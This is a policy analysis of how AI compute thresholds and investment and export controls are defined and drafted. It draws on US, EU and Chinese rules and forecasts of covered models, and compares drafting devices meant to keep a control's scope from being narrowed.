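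The 2022 rule applied only when both conditions were met, so deleting one widened the control. Conversely, California's legislators narrowed SB 1047 by adding a cost test to its compute threshold. Anyone comparing two versions of a definition has to check the numbers and whether "and" or "or" joins the conditions.

### Why a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year

Chip limits apply to a few companies' products, whereas compute thresholds apply to models, and the number of large ones is growing quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models would pass the two best-known thresholds.

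| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Far more models pass the lower figure of 10^23, which the Treasury used for its notice requirement and the European Commission uses as a rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The research group Epoch AI had counted 81 models above that figure by April 2024.

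The forecast starts from the total computing power used for AI, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assume that 40 percent of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divide this share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger together received between 8 and 12.6 times as much computing.

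This pattern explains why the number of covered models keeps rising. If each tenfold band of model sizes receives about ten times the total computing of the band below it, every band holds roughly the same number of new models. A threshold of 10^25 operations covers one band when the largest model uses 10^26 and two when the largest uses 10^27. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers another band about every year and a half.

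A threshold that moves with the largest model would keep the number of models covered each year fairly steady. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would take in a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

The forecast may be higher or lower than the number of models that end up regulated. Neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model released only in China, and some developers might keep a model out of Europe to avoid the rules. But the database undercounts smaller models, and companies that modify someone else's model may have duties too. The pattern also predates developers' shift towards using more computing after the main training run. If they now put less of their computing into ever larger runs, the forecast is probably too high.

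### Capable models below the threshold

As more models pass a threshold, the models below it also become more capable. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, and a developer could then offer it in a model just under the EU's threshold.

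In December 2024, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. It reported results comparable to those of leading American models, but outside estimates put the model's training compute at about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to fall outside the 2022 rule.

Distillation is another way to stay under a threshold, because a small model trained on a larger one's answers can gain much of its skill with a fraction of the computing. The Treasury's 2024 preamble and a recital of the EU Act are both meant to count some of the larger model's computing, but that is hard if the larger model belongs to someone else. A company that buys answers through a rival's paid service may not know how much computing went into the model that produced them.

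Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model after training. A model can reason longer about a problem, or try it a hundred times and pick the best attempt, and get results that once needed a much larger model. Software that lets a model search, run code and check its work improves results further. Two companies could run the same model, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, one as a simple chatbot and the other as a hacking tool that runs continuously, and a compute threshold would treat them alike.

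### Why thresholds are tempting to narrow

A threshold therefore becomes less accurate in two ways, covering more ordinary models and missing more strong ones. A regulator can cite the first problem to raise it or the second to lower it. Companies support raising it because each newly covered model brings its developer new costs. People who might be harmed by a model below the threshold seldom know that it exists, so they are less likely to press for lowering it.

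Regulators can easily raise a threshold and present the change as maintenance. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without reopening the Act. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 in April 2025 would have cut the number of models above it from about 30 to 2. On the median forecasts, the same change at the end of 2028 would cut the number from 165 to 81. That is a smaller percentage cut, but it would exempt 84 models instead of about 28, and those models would be more capable than the ones a 2025 change would have exempted.

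Raising the threshold is not always harmful. The staff who supervise 30 models might do a poor job with 165, and a regulator that checks the strongest 81 properly may prevent more harm than one that checks all 165 superficially. But the argument that the technology has moved on supports a higher threshold only if the models it would exempt are no longer dangerous, and the falling cost of building capable models suggests that many still would be.

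### Who is the developer of a modified model?

A rule on large models also has to settle when a company that trains someone else's model further becomes its developer. Under the Commission's test, the company becomes the provider, the Act's word for the responsible developer, if its further training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If it can't find out or estimate that amount, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original has systemic risk, in which case it takes on the upper-tier duties.

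Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. A company that uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train it further exceeds the threshold of 6.7 × 10^24 and becomes a provider. A company that uses 10^21 operations to remove the model's refusals does not, because it is more than six thousand times below the threshold, although its version is probably more dangerous.

A ratio also produces odd results for the largest models. If a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a third of that is 3.3 × 10^25, so a company could use 3 × 10^25 operations to modify it without becoming its provider. If the company had used the same amount to train its own model, the Commission would presume that the model posed systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding and call the one-third threshold an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still treat an extreme case differently.

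SB 1047's drafters changed its threshold from a percentage to a fixed number of operations, while the Treasury's 2024 exemption for internal fine-tuning depends on purpose. Under the purpose test, the rule would cover the company that removes a model's refusals and sells the result. It would also cover a small firm that adapts a model to sell homework help, if the rule's other conditions applied.

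### Is the difficulty a pretext?

Industry groups and officials reluctant to impose controls often say that a technology is too hard to define. The claim serves their interests, so it may be an excuse. One way to test this is to look at officials who wanted a control. If the difficulty were only an excuse, they should have had little trouble writing one that worked.

The chip rules show that regulators did have trouble defining the technology. BIS wanted a strict control in 2022 and had engineers and an advisory committee, yet a leading company found a way around the rule within about a month. BIS received 43 comments on the rule. Several commenters asked for a formula or an explanation, and BIS granted those requests in a later rule that covered more chips. It mostly refused requests to narrow the rule, such as by excluding computers that contain a single restricted chip. This pattern would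 be unlikely if the difficulty were a pretext for narrowing the rule.

By contrast, the Treasury's October 2026 proposal covers biotechnology, mostly without technical limits. According to Rhodium Group, officials had often justified leaving biotechnology out of technology controls by saying that they didn't know how to define the sensitive investments or set technical limits. The change is most striking for brain-computer interfaces, which BIS listed in 2018 as a possible target for export controls but still doesn't control. The Treasury's proposal, as WilmerHale summarises it, covers them in one clause that includes invasive, partially invasive, noninvasive and hybrid systems, along with their software.

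Officials could therefore have defined the technology all along, if they had been willing to accept a crude definition. Their reluctance may have been sincere, since a crude export control would require licences for harmless shipments to hospitals and universities, while a crude ban on investing in Chinese companies mostly just deprives investors of some opportunities. Still, officials who say they can't define a technology usually mean that they can't do so without covering things they would rather leave alone, and how much needless coverage to accept is a political choice. The difficulty of definition explains why precise controls have gaps, but not why a government would leave a technology uncontrolled for eight years.

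### The Treasury's way out

The Treasury's October 2026 proposal drops the 2024 thresholds for AI and sets no new ones. Rhodium Group interprets this as the Treasury recognizing that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The timing is consistent with that interpretation, since the thresholds were less than two years old when the Treasury proposed to drop them.

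The replacement defines a "super intelligence" system to include anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, drones and self-driving cars. Americans could not invest in DeepSeek, in a maker of warehouse robots, or in a carmaker that writes its own driver-assistance software. Because the size of the model would not matter, developers could no longer escape the definition through distillation, more efficient training or computing done after training. The biotechnology clauses are just as broad, covering vaccines and biofuels along with toxins and explosives.

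The proposal would stop investment in a Chinese company whose small model is excellent at finding software flaws. The 2024 rule generally allowed such an investment if the investor reported it. But the proposal would also stop investment in many harmless firms.

The scope of even a flat ban depends on how "develop" is defined, because the ban applies to companies that develop a system. A Chinese carmaker might buy its driving software from a supplier and adjust it for local roads. To decide whether changes like these count as development, the Commission set a threshold of one third, and the Treasury used the word "substantive" in 2024. If the Treasury adopts the ban, companies and their lawyers will have every reason to press for a narrow definition, which could exempt more companies than a new threshold would.

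## Which drafting choices keep a control's scope, and what do they cost?

A control's scope depends on its definition of the technology and on clauses that set who has to act before the rule can change and what applies in the meantime. Drafters have about a dozen ways to write these clauses. Most protect against one kind of narrowing and do little about the others.

### A minimum in the statute, with a date

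A legislature can set the least that an agency must do, and a deadline for doing it:

> By 1 July 2028 the Secretary shall adopt a final rule that covers at least the sectors listed in subsection (b). The Secretary may add sectors but may not remove any.

Listing the covered technologies and setting a deadline in the statute guards against an agency that never writes the rule. Section 1758 had neither, and its only AI control lapsed. The COINS Act has both, and Rhodium Group calls it a "forcing function" for the administration's review of the investment rules. The Treasury proposed its new rule on day 308 of the 450 that Congress allowed.

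Requiring a rule to cover certain sectors protects its scope less than it seems to if the agency also sets the technical limits. A ban on investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^28 operations would nominally cover AI but probably affect no company.

Passing a statutory minimum takes bargaining, which can add exceptions. In 2024 the Treasury refused to exempt banks that briefly buy shares to resell them in a stock offering. *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, lists such an exception among those Congress wrote into the Act, along with new ones for very small deals and for "administrative or ordinary business transactions". The $50,000 threshold in the October 2026 proposal seems to carry out the exception for small deals. An agency can't remove exceptions like these on its own.

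Congress also overruled the Treasury in the other direction. The department had declined to publish a list of covered Chinese companies, but the Act now requires a public, non-exhaustive database of them.

### A default that applies if the agency does nothing

A deadline alone has little force if nothing happens when the agency misses it. A default rule supplies the consequence:

> If the Agency has not adopted a threshold by 1 January 2028, this section applies to every model trained with more than 10^25 operations until the Agency adopts one.

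The best-known US example is a 1984 hazardous waste law. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards in stages, and banned burying any listed waste that still had no standard after the final deadline in May 1990. Companies that produced the waste therefore needed the agency to finish, and it issued the last standards as the deadline arrived. If missing a deadline leaves firms unregulated, they gain from delay instead.

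The default fails if the body that set it is willing to change it. The EU's high-risk rules had a fixed start date that did not depend on technical standards being ready, but legislators postponed it when the standards were late. A strict default is also crude because its drafters have to choose the figure years ahead, and an agency may rush out a poor standard to avoid a ban.

### Interim final rules

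> This rule takes effect on publication. The Bureau will accept comments for 60 days and will publish its response within 180 days.

An interim final rule leaves companies no time to stockpile or to bargain over a public draft. BIS issued its remote access rule this way in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and put it into force on the 19th, with 30 days' grace for qualifying shipments already on their way. Newspapers had been reporting the plan since August, so the rule was only a partial surprise.

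Issuing a rule quickly does not protect it afterwards. BIS issued both the AI Diffusion rule and the affiliates rule as interim final rules, then abandoned the first and suspended the second. The Diffusion rule also gave exporters 120 days to comply, which put its compliance date in the next administration. An agency that uses an interim final rule for speed loses most of the benefit if it then delays compliance.

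Agencies leave out the second sentence of the sample clause. If it is missing, officials can collect comments without answering them, as BIS has so far done with comments on the affiliates rule. Errors that a commenter would have caught also go straight into force.

### Numbered alternatives

> The Department will adopt one of these thresholds: (1) 10^23, (2) 10^24 or (3) 10^25 operations.

Listing a strict option in a proposal keeps it available for the final rule under the "logical outgrowth" doctrine, and the Treasury did this for its compute thresholds in June 2024. In the same proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the department only asked whether its definition should account for models that companies can retrain to remove safety features, and for techniques that raise a model's performance in other ways. It proposed no wording for either, and the final rule has no separate trigger for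 them. A question gives the public weaker notice than a draft clause, and commenters can ignore it.

The drawback of listing options is that companies can see how far the agency is prepared to loosen the control. They can then argue for the loosest option instead of a figure the agency would never accept.

### Thresholds that officials can move

> The Agency shall review the threshold every year and may lower it by rule. Before raising it, the Agency shall publish how many models the control would no longer cover and what it knows about their capabilities.

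Without such a clause, a threshold gets worse with age and only a new rule can fix it. The power to update a threshold is common, but the conditions in the last sentence are not. The European Commission, for example, can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold without reopening the Act.

A drafter can also write a control that applies to anything meeting either a fixed threshold or a relative one. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would restrict a large model if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns), or ranks among the world's ten most capable. The ranking test stays current without amendment, but it depends on whose ranking officials use, and a developer can't know in advance whether its model will rank in the top ten.

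### Catch-all clauses and letters to single firms

A catch-all control depends on the end use or the buyer, whatever the item's specification:

> An exporter needs a licence for any item if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the item to train models for a foreign army, or if the Bureau has told the exporter so in writing.

A letter to a company can restrict products designed to fall just under a technical limit. Nvidia's H20 chip was within every published limit, but the government stopped its sales with a letter. In August 2022, officials similarly told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips needed licences for China, about six weeks before the public rule appeared. But only three months after the H20 letter, officials promised to grant the licences, and they didn't have to amend a regulation to do so.

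The remote access rule shows how a catch-all can follow an item after its sale, since it binds whoever now holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original export. But a catch-all depends on what people know, so a seller could avoid it by not asking questions. Drafters therefore extend it to people who had "reason to know". In an example from the Treasury's 2024 proposal, an investor puts money into a foreign fund whose manager has mostly backed Chinese AI companies and whose prospectus says the fund will do the same. If the fund later invests in a covered company, the proposal treats the investor as having known.

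Such clauses are expensive for honest firms, which must investigate customers who turn out to be harmless. The drawback of letters is that officials can write to one company and not its rival, and the public may learn of a letter only if the recipient discloses it to shareholders.

### Lists that turn a notice into a ban

> An investor shall not make a notifiable investment in a company if that company or an affiliate appears on a list in Annex A.

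Drafters can tie a rule to lists of companies, because a company can't change its history as easily as it can keep its models below a compute threshold. The 2024 investment rule used several lists, including the Entity List. WilmerHale reports that the October 2026 proposal would add the Pentagon's 1260H List, which names companies the Pentagon considers linked to China's military, and a coming list of biotechnology companies of concern. Under the proposal, an American could invest in a Wuxi factory that makes older types of chips for washing machines and notify the Treasury afterwards, but the investment would be illegal if a sister company of the factory were on the Pentagon's list.

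A rule that borrows a list also depends on how the department that keeps the list maintains it. BIS stopped adding companies to the Entity List in October 2025, so any rule relying on that list alone would have stopped expanding too. Using lists from two departments somewhat reduces this risk. The drawback is that officials who add a company for one purpose now also cut it off from American capital, perhaps without having considered whether they should.

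### Ownership and anti-evasion clauses

> This part treats a company as listed if listed persons together hold 50 percent of it, directly or through other companies, or can direct its management by contract or otherwise.

The 50 percent test catches subsidiaries set up to avoid a list. The Treasury wrote in the Federal Register that it wanted a "bright line" that investors could apply easily. In one of its examples, six Chinese citizens each hold 10 percent of a company based outside China. Together they hold 60 percent, so the company counts as Chinese. A second company also counts as Chinese because the first controls 60 percent of its board's votes.

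The 50 percent ownership line can give strange results. If Chinese investors own half of company A, A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, then C counts as Chinese although the investors' share of it is only 12.5 percent, while a company in which they directly hold 49 percent does not. The October 2026 proposal adds wording about directing management, which would deal with the second case. But whether a company counts as Chinese would then be a matter of judgement, and lawyers would have to read contracts that an outside investor may never see.

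The affiliates rule was the largest use of an ownership clause in export controls, and it lasted six weeks. One drawback was the diplomatic reaction. On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS announced the rule, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued six announcements of new controls on rare earths, batteries and other materials. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the affiliates rule. An ownership clause adds thousands of companies to a list at once, so their government is likely to see it as a much larger step than a few new listings.

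### Notice duties that gather data

> An investor shall report each covered deal within 30 days. The Department shall publish the number of reports each year, by sector, and say whether any threshold should change.

Drafters who can't yet say where a ban should start can require reports first. The Treasury defended its notice tier this way in 2024, saying the filings would help officials see trends in capital flows and judge whether to act. It kept the tier despite requests to abolish it, perhaps because companies have less reason to fight a reporting duty than a ban.

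About 100 filings in 21 months is a small sample for setting a threshold, and the Treasury has now proposed to ban the AI deals outright. It also proposed biotechnology bans without a notification stage, although Rhodium Group had expected it to make most biotechnology investments notifiable first to learn about the risks. The COINS Act may make better use of the data. White & Case says the act requires an annual report to Congress on the filings, current trends and possible additions to the covered technologies.

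Officials may end up using the notice as a substitute for the control, since they can cite it as action even though they receive it only after the money has moved.

### Severability clauses

> If a court holds any provision of this part invalid, the rest remains in force. The Department would have adopted paragraph (a)(2) without paragraph (a)(1).

A severability clause asks courts to remove only the unlawful part of a rule. It offers some protection from judges but doesn't stop ministers or lobbyists from narrowing the rule. An explanation of why the remainder makes sense alone also matters, because courts want to know that it does. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a federal air pollution plan covering 23 states after other courts had blocked steps it depended on for 12 of them. The agency had included a severability clause, but the Court found that it had probably not explained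 why the plan would work with fewer states.

The severability clause also needs a narrower provision to preserve. If the Treasury bans investment in developers of any AI system and a court rejects the ban as too broad, severability might save the chip provisions but leave no AI provisions. A safer draft would put the general ban in one paragraph and a ban limited to systems above 10^25 operations in another, so that the second could remain in force if a court struck down the first.

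A severability clause is easy to include, but it can leave a rule with unintended effects. If a court struck out the remote access rule's exemption for American-owned buyers and kept the rest, those buyers would need licences that BIS never meant to require.

A clause on past conduct similarly preserves a control's scope when an agency replaces its own rule. The US Treasury proposes to keep the 2024 investment rule in force for deals made while it applied, so a new rule would not excuse earlier violations.

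### Duties that apply while the list is pending

A public draft warns companies to act before it becomes law. The Treasury's 2024 rule gave investors 66 days in which to sign commitments that would stay exempt. A drafter can close most of that gap:

> From today until the final list takes effect, an exporter shall register before exporting any technology on the draft list, including under contracts already in progress.

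China did this on 16 October 2026. It keeps a catalogue of technologies, and Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export those it lists as prohibited, need a licence for those it lists as restricted, and may export the rest after registering the contract. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the others in biomedicine and solar power. Comments were open until 15 November, but MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the announcement that carried the draft, made registration compulsory from the day of publication. An exporter must register before it does any of the following:

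- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- licenses someone abroad to use it;
- comes under foreign ownership or control;
- does anything else for which the ministry demands registration.

The form covers the technology's recipient, purpose and approximate price. The announcement sets no test for refusing a registration, so even a technology on the draft's prohibited list can apparently still leave the country in the meantime, unless another law stops it. The ministry gains information and a chance to intervene, and the last item lets it widen the registration duty by notice.

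The clause on foreign ownership fits the case of Manus, a start-up that moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article on the draft, 荣 (2026) credits the Manus affair with shaping the policy. The Treasury's proposed test of control is probably a response to Manus too, so both governments may now be drafting rules in response to its move.

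The pending duty is broad in time, but the list is fairly narrow. According to 荣, three Chinese models exceed the two-trillion-parameter limit: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks among the world's top ten, so the ranking test would cover it. The draft excludes technology that is already public, including open-source releases, which removes DeepSeek's model and the open versions of Kimi and Qwen. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 is closed.

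MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's questions and answers on the draft, adds that foreign customers can keep using restricted models through apps and programming interfaces. A company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, which would be automatic in lower-risk cases such as installing it on its own cloud. Future open-source releases of listed technology would also get automatic licences.

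Some of these exemptions may be the result of earlier bargaining. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing, and in July the Trivium China Podcast discussed reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu had taken part in talks on export controls. Because there is no earlier public text, outsiders cannot measure what those talks removed.

The registration duty has two drawbacks. Exporters must decide for themselves whether an unfinished list covers them. The announcement also sets no deadline for the ministries to finish the list, so a slow ministry could leave the interim duty in place for years without having to defend a final rule.

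### How the devices compare

The ratings below are judgements from a small number of cases, several of them only weeks old.

| Device | Resists narrowing before adoption | Resists reversal afterwards | Risk of covering too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum with a deadline | Low in the legislature, high in the agency | High | Medium |
| Strict default if the agency does nothing | Low in the legislature, high in the agency | High, unless legislators move the date | High |
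| Interim final rule | High | Low | High |
| Numbered alternatives | Medium | No effect | Low |
| Threshold with a conditional power to update | Low | Medium | Low |
| Catch-all clause or letter to a firm | High | Low | High for the clause, low for the letter |
| List that turns a notice into a ban | Medium | Medium, depending on who keeps the list | Medium |
| Ownership and anti-evasion clause | Medium | Low when an agency adopts it alone | High |
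| Notice duty | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Severability clause | No effect | Medium, against courts only | Low |
| Duty while the list is pending | High | Low | Medium |

No drafting device is consistently strong on both kinds of resistance. A minister who can impose a control without anyone's approval can usually remove it the same way. The US affiliates rule and China's response to it are both examples. According to a Pillsbury alert, China's October 2025 rare-earth controls would have covered foreign products in which controlled Chinese material made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The alert also reports that China suspended some of its controls on critical minerals. Because each government had drafted very broadly, it had a large concession to offer.

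A statute takes longer to undo because a majority has to vote for the change, but its supporters had to accept exceptions to win the majority that passed it. Statutes aren't permanent, though. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI less than two years after publishing them, and Colorado postponed its AI law before it took effect.

A legislature can combine the two by setting a modest minimum that no agency may go below and letting the agency add to it quickly. For instance, if the Treasury withdrew the biotechnology ban it added in October, the five sectors named by Congress would still be covered.

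### Redrafting a reporting duty

Suppose a legislature wants a government agency to know about every very large AI model before anyone puts it to use. The first draft is short:

> (a) A developer that trains an AI model with more than 10^25 operations shall report it to the Agency before anyone uses the model.
>
> (b) The report shall include the results of safety tests and the measures that protect the model's weights.

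Companies will argue, with some justification, that 10^25 is out of date and will soon cover ordinary models, and they will ask for 10^26. Under Kumar and Manning's forecasts, that change would remove about half of the covered models at the end of 2028. But the complaint is about the work involved, so the drafter can reduce the work and keep the threshold. If, for example, developers train 60 such models in a year, a full report takes 200 hours, and a notice takes two, then the first draft, which requires a full report on every model, would take 12,000 hours. Requiring full reports on only the 20 largest or most capable models, and notices for the rest, would reduce the total to 4,080 hours, and the agency would still be told about all 60.

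The industry will also say that nobody knows which operations to count, such as whether to include those used for later training or for producing text with another company's model. It prefers to count only the main training run. That would exempt a developer that used 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^24 to generate training data, a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The drafter can instead count everything and accept honest estimates.

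The last complaint is about trade secrets. Companies may ask to leave out the test results or to make reporting voluntary. Confidentiality answers the complaint, since the aim is for the agency to know and not the public. The redraft looks like this:

> (a) A developer that trains an AI model with more than 10^25 operations shall give the Agency its name, its training compute and a contact before anyone uses the model, except to test it. (b) The developer shall also report the results of safety tests and the measures that protect the weights if the model used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run whose compute the Agency has published, matched a specialist in a test of hacking or weapons design, or has not taken such a test. If the Agency has published no such figure in the past year, every developer under (a) shall report this information. (c) Training compute includes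 later training by the developer or its affiliates and the computing used to produce training data, including by another firm's model. An honest estimate is enough. A developer that cannot estimate another firm's share shall give notice if its own computing exceeds 3 × 10^24 operations. (d) The Agency shall keep reports confidential and publish each year how many it received. (e) The Agency may lower the threshold in (a) by rule. Before raising it, the Agency shall publish how many models the duty would no longer cover and what abilities their reports showed. (f) This section applies 60 days after enactment, even if the Agency has not issued a form.

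Companies have a reason to want the agency to act, because under the default in (b) they must file more if it does nothing. The words "or has not taken such a test" prevent a developer from avoiding the full report by skipping the test. The agency would have to round the compute figure it publishes, because the exact figure would reveal the leading developer's.

The redraft is more than five times as long as the original, and every added sentence could be disputed in court. Both drafts also leave out a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations that is very good at hacking, unless its developer trained it on another firm's model and can't estimate the computing. Covering every such model would require thousands of small developers to run tests, which would justify the complaint about burden.

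### Objections on principle

Some people object to these devices even where they work, because interim rules, letters and pending lists all bind people before they can comment, and officials who hear no criticism make avoidable mistakes. There is a good case for acting first when a control covers something people can buy or sign within a few weeks, since advance warning can defeat it. That justifies taking comments later, but not failing to answer them within a fixed time. The case is weak for a duty like the reporting rule above, because people can't escape it by acting before it takes effect.

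The legal objection to broad clauses is that they invite lawsuits, and a control no longer protects anyone if a court strikes it down. This objection is strongest when an agency relies on an old or vague statute, especially since *Loper Bright*, and much weaker when the legislature itself writes the default or the ownership test. Companies still need fair warning of what is illegal, and a letter gives its recipient better warning than a vague catch-all does. But US export controls are largely exempt from ordinary court review, so the objection there is partly that these provisions are too hard to challenge. For example, a company that receives an unjustified letter has few ways to fight it.

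The burden on harmless firms is the hardest objection to answer, because the drafting choices that best preserve a control's scope also tend to cover too much. A drafter can apply a light duty across the broad scope and reserve the heavy duty for a smaller group. China tries to do this with automatic licences, which the ministry promises to approve almost as soon as a company files. This works only if the ministry keeps that promise. American chip companies waited 76 days on average for licences to ship to allies, and a small exporter can lose a sale over a delay like that. If the agency lacks the staff to clear harmless cases quickly, the honest choice is a narrower rule, or a notice requirement with no approval attached.
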